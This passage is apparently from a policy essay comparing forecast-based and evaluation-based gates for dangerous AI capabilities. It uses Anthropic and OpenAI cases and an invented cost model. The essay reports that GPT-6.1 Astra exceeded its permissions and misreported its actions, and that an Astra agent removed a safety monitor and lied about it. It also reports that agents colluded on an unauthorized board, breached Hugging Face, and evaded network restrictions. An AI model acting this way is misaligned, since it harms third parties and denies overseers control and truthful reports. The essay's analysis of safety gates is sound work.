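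A more precise forecast would have added little protection against misuse by customers, but it might have helped against theft. ASL-3 security involved more than 100 controls. For example, two people had to approve access to the weights, and Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are such a large file, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft. Any control that was ready only at launch left the weights less protected during training, whereas a forecast gate would have required the controls before training began.

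Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold. In the meantime, the protections used some extra compute and occasionally blocked harmless questions. The main argument for acting when a company "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed the threshold is that it can reverse the precaution but not a theft or a weapons attack. The argument is weaker when the safeguards don't exist yet, because the precaution is then a pause of unknown length.

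### Astra, from suspicion to confirmation

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, based on a few days of test results and expert judgment. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold, after experts saw the model find unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

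OpenAI immediately paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring the model for risky actions whenever it could use tools, including in training and tests. Waiting for confirmation would have delayed these steps by 25 days.

The tests were therefore in time to protect the public. Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters would still need to catch the remaining attempts, about one in twelve. OpenAI also planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

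The tests came late for Astra's development. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development for models at the Critical level, but work on Astra had gone ahead under weaker controls until August. Neither announcement gives the date Astra gained the capability, so outsiders can't calculate the evaluation lag.

Even a vague forecast could have done better here. OpenAI had first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and the newest models had since exceeded AISI's trends. If OpenAI had forecast an exact date, it would probably have picked one that was too late, but it could have assumed that its next flagship might reach Critical and put the controls in place before training it. It did something similar in June 2025, when it set out stronger safeguards as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

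### GPT-6.1 Astra, a release that tests stopped

OpenAI planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the company shelved the release in September because the model sometimes exceeded its permissions and did not always report its actions accurately. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

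OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behavior rather than a capability threshold, but the decision worked like an evaluation gate. Testing before release prevented harm to customers. It did less to prevent harm inside the company, because OpenAI planned to keep refining the underlying model, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

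A forecast would probably have failed. OpenAI had tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 percent of the tests and Astra in none, and OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected the next model to behave at least as well as Astra.

Other evidence should have made a forecaster less confident. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in AISI's simulations. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that an Astra agent had removed a safety monitor from code and lied about it. A score of zero on one test of behavior does not put an upper bound on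 how a model will behave elsewhere, just as a low score on a capability test does not put an upper bound on what it can do.

### The breach that began with a test

OpenAI's agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that it had turned off its customer filters so that it could measure the most the models could do. That is good elicitation, but it also removed protection. OpenAI later found that in such tests, its normal ChatGPT setup can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems.

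OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most were trying to learn how the test would score them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates:

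| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An agent gains internet access that OpenAI had not allowed |
| Late May | An internal team notices such access and some activity on a message board |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage caused by agents, and later resumes testing |
| July 11 and 12 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
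| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The alert came eight days after the break-in began, and OpenAI made the connection almost eight weeks after an agent first gained forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know how significant the message board was.

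Better scoring would not have helped much. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. The break-in did not raise the agents' scores, so someone who looked only at the scores would have seen models failing very hard tasks. A check at release would also have missed the danger, because the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

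OpenAI then deactivated the prototype and encrypted its weights, much like the lockdown in Anthropic's 2023 protocol. This prevented further harm from that model, but agents had already taken some private data from Hugging Face and copied private test material into a public dataset.

A forecast based on effective compute might also have allowed the run. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to Sol, which it rated High rather than Critical. The prototype's persistence and its tendency to go outside its task mattered as much as its skill, and capability forecasts don't cover either trait.

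During a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents increasingly probed the systems around them and communicated without permission. OpenAI measured this trend only after the breach. If it had measured the trend during training, it would have had a reason to isolate the model before giving it a hacking test.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be too favorable, since the company improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident. METR and its partner in the investigation, Redwood Research, did not check the claim. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of safeguards among the questions outside their agreement with OpenAI.

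### Stopping a model in minutes

OpenAI has since shortened its response time. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later.

In August, OpenAI adopted a stricter standard for its most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is precautionary activation for a single run, with minutes instead of weeks to decide. By November, OpenAI had a system to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order and to halt training automatically if monitors detected that a model had reached the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞.

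Both measures reduce the harm a model can do after it crosses a capability threshold and before anyone finds out, which makes relying on tests less dangerous. Neither can show whether a model has crossed the threshold, and they do little against a thief who already has a copy of the weights.

### Comparing the cost of the two gates

The numbers in this comparison are invented. Suppose a planned training run has a 10 percent chance of producing a model past a threshold. If that happens without safeguards, it does 100 units of harm. Delaying a harmless run does 5 units of harm.

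The forecast catches 70 percent of crossings and gives a false alarm for 30 percent of harmless runs. The test catches 90 percent and gives a false alarm for 10 percent. Both gates cause a delay after a correct alarm, so the comparison leaves that delay out.

A forecast gate has two costs, the harm from crossings it misses and the delays it causes needlessly:

0.1 × 0.3 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 = 3 + 1.35 = 4.35

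An evaluation gate has a third cost, because some harm may occur before the test reports. If s is the share of the harm that comes that early, the expected cost is

0.1 × 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 × s = 1.45 + 9s

| Share of harm before the test reports | Forecast gate | Evaluation gate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.35 | 1.90 |
| About 32% | 4.35 | 4.35 |
| 50% | 4.35 | 5.95 |
| 100% | 4.35 | 10.45 |

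The test is more accurate than the forecast in both respects, but the evaluation gate does worse overall once about a third of the harm happens before the test detects the crossing. Misuse of Claude Opus 4 by customers belongs near the top of the table, since Anthropic tested the model before anyone outside the company could use it. The Hugging Face breach belongs in the last row, because all of the damage happened before the alert.

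In that row, even a forecast that caught only 10 percent of crossings would cost slightly less than the test, at 10.35. But a forecast of capability might catch less than 10 percent of cases like the breach. Containment may reduce the cost more. If monitoring and isolation cut the early share from 50 percent to 5, the evaluation gate's cost falls by 4.05, compared with a reduction of only 1.60 from switching to the forecast gate.

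The result also depends on how likely a crossing is. If the chance is 1 percent instead of 10, the forecast gate's loss is about 1.79, and the evaluation gate's loss is at most 1.50 even if all the harm comes early. Most of the forecast gate's loss then comes from delaying harmless runs. Two people who agree on every other number can therefore prefer different gates if they disagree about how likely a crossing is.

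A developer could also use both gates, testing every run that the forecast lets through. If the two gates err independently, and a run that the forecast delays needlessly is not delayed again, the expected cost is 1.97 + 2.7s. That is about 2.10 when 5 percent of the harm is early and 3.32 when half of it is. Using both gates has a lower expected cost than testing alone once the early share is above about 8 percent. This advantage shrinks if the forecast and the test miss the same models, as they might when a capability appears without warning signs.

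### False alarms and late alarms

The comparison treats a needless delay as a one-time loss of 5, but false alarms can also weaken the commitment. Out of 100 such runs, the forecast gate would stop 34, including 27 harmless ones, while the evaluation gate would stop 18, including 9 harmless ones.

With these costs, a developer should act on any alarm that has more than about a 5 percent chance of being right. Forecast alarms are right about 21 percent of the time, so they are worth obeying. But after several needless delays, managers may start to ignore the forecasts or rewrite the rule so that it rarely applies. If this damage to the commitment adds another 5 to the cost of each false alarm, the forecast gate costs 5.70, and the evaluation gate is cheaper unless more than about 42 percent of the harm comes early.

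Supporters of a forecast gate can reply that late discovery also weakens commitments. A developer that has already paid for the training has a strong reason to decide that the threshold meant something else, or that its existing safeguards are good enough. Karnofsky saw this pressure at Anthropic under the old policy.

Competition can add to the harm of discovering a threshold late. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work only days after Anthropic had defended its existing safeguards as strong enough to carry on at full speed. Both companies were preparing for expected stock-market listings. Anthropic may have been right, but a company competing under those conditions has a financial reason to conclude that its safeguards are sufficient even when they aren't.

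If the developer explains away one in four correct test alarms and continues without safeguards, the loss under the evaluation gate is 3.70 + 6.75s, and the forecast gate has the lower loss once about 10 percent of the harm comes early. This comparison assumes the developer obeys every forecast, which is generous to the forecast gate because a prediction is easier to dispute than a working attack. OpenAI's decisions on Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra also show that a developer will sometimes accept a test result that is expensive to act on. They are weak evidence about whether a developer would accept a longer delay, since OpenAI judged Astra safe enough to release within a month of the first alarm.

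A limit that several companies share might reduce both problems. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers would agree not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior better. The Vanguard USA gives his figures as loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity and the quantity that scaling laws predict. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's internal code, and GPT-4 had about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in hacking and mathematics, and it expects more between 0.68 and 0.70.

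This could work as a forecast gate, because loss is the quantity forecasters predict best. If each tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by 10 percent, as in the earlier example, reducing loss from 0.76 (that of a recent OpenAI model) to 0.70 takes about six times as much effective compute. A developer could calculate this before training, and an agreed number leaves less room for reinterpretation than a phrase such as "critical capability".

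A model's loss is only loosely connected to how dangerous it is. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70, and that he presents this range as an extrapolation, not as the limit itself. Developers also measure loss on different data. Training a model to reason at length can make it more capable without lowering its loss, so a model could become dangerous without crossing the limit.

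On November 30 OpenAI asked leading developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they cross each new capability threshold. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026) describes one purpose of the proposal as keeping cautious companies from losing business to less cautious ones. If every competitor had to stop at the same threshold, a company would lose less of its market to a false alarm and gain less by explaining away a real one.
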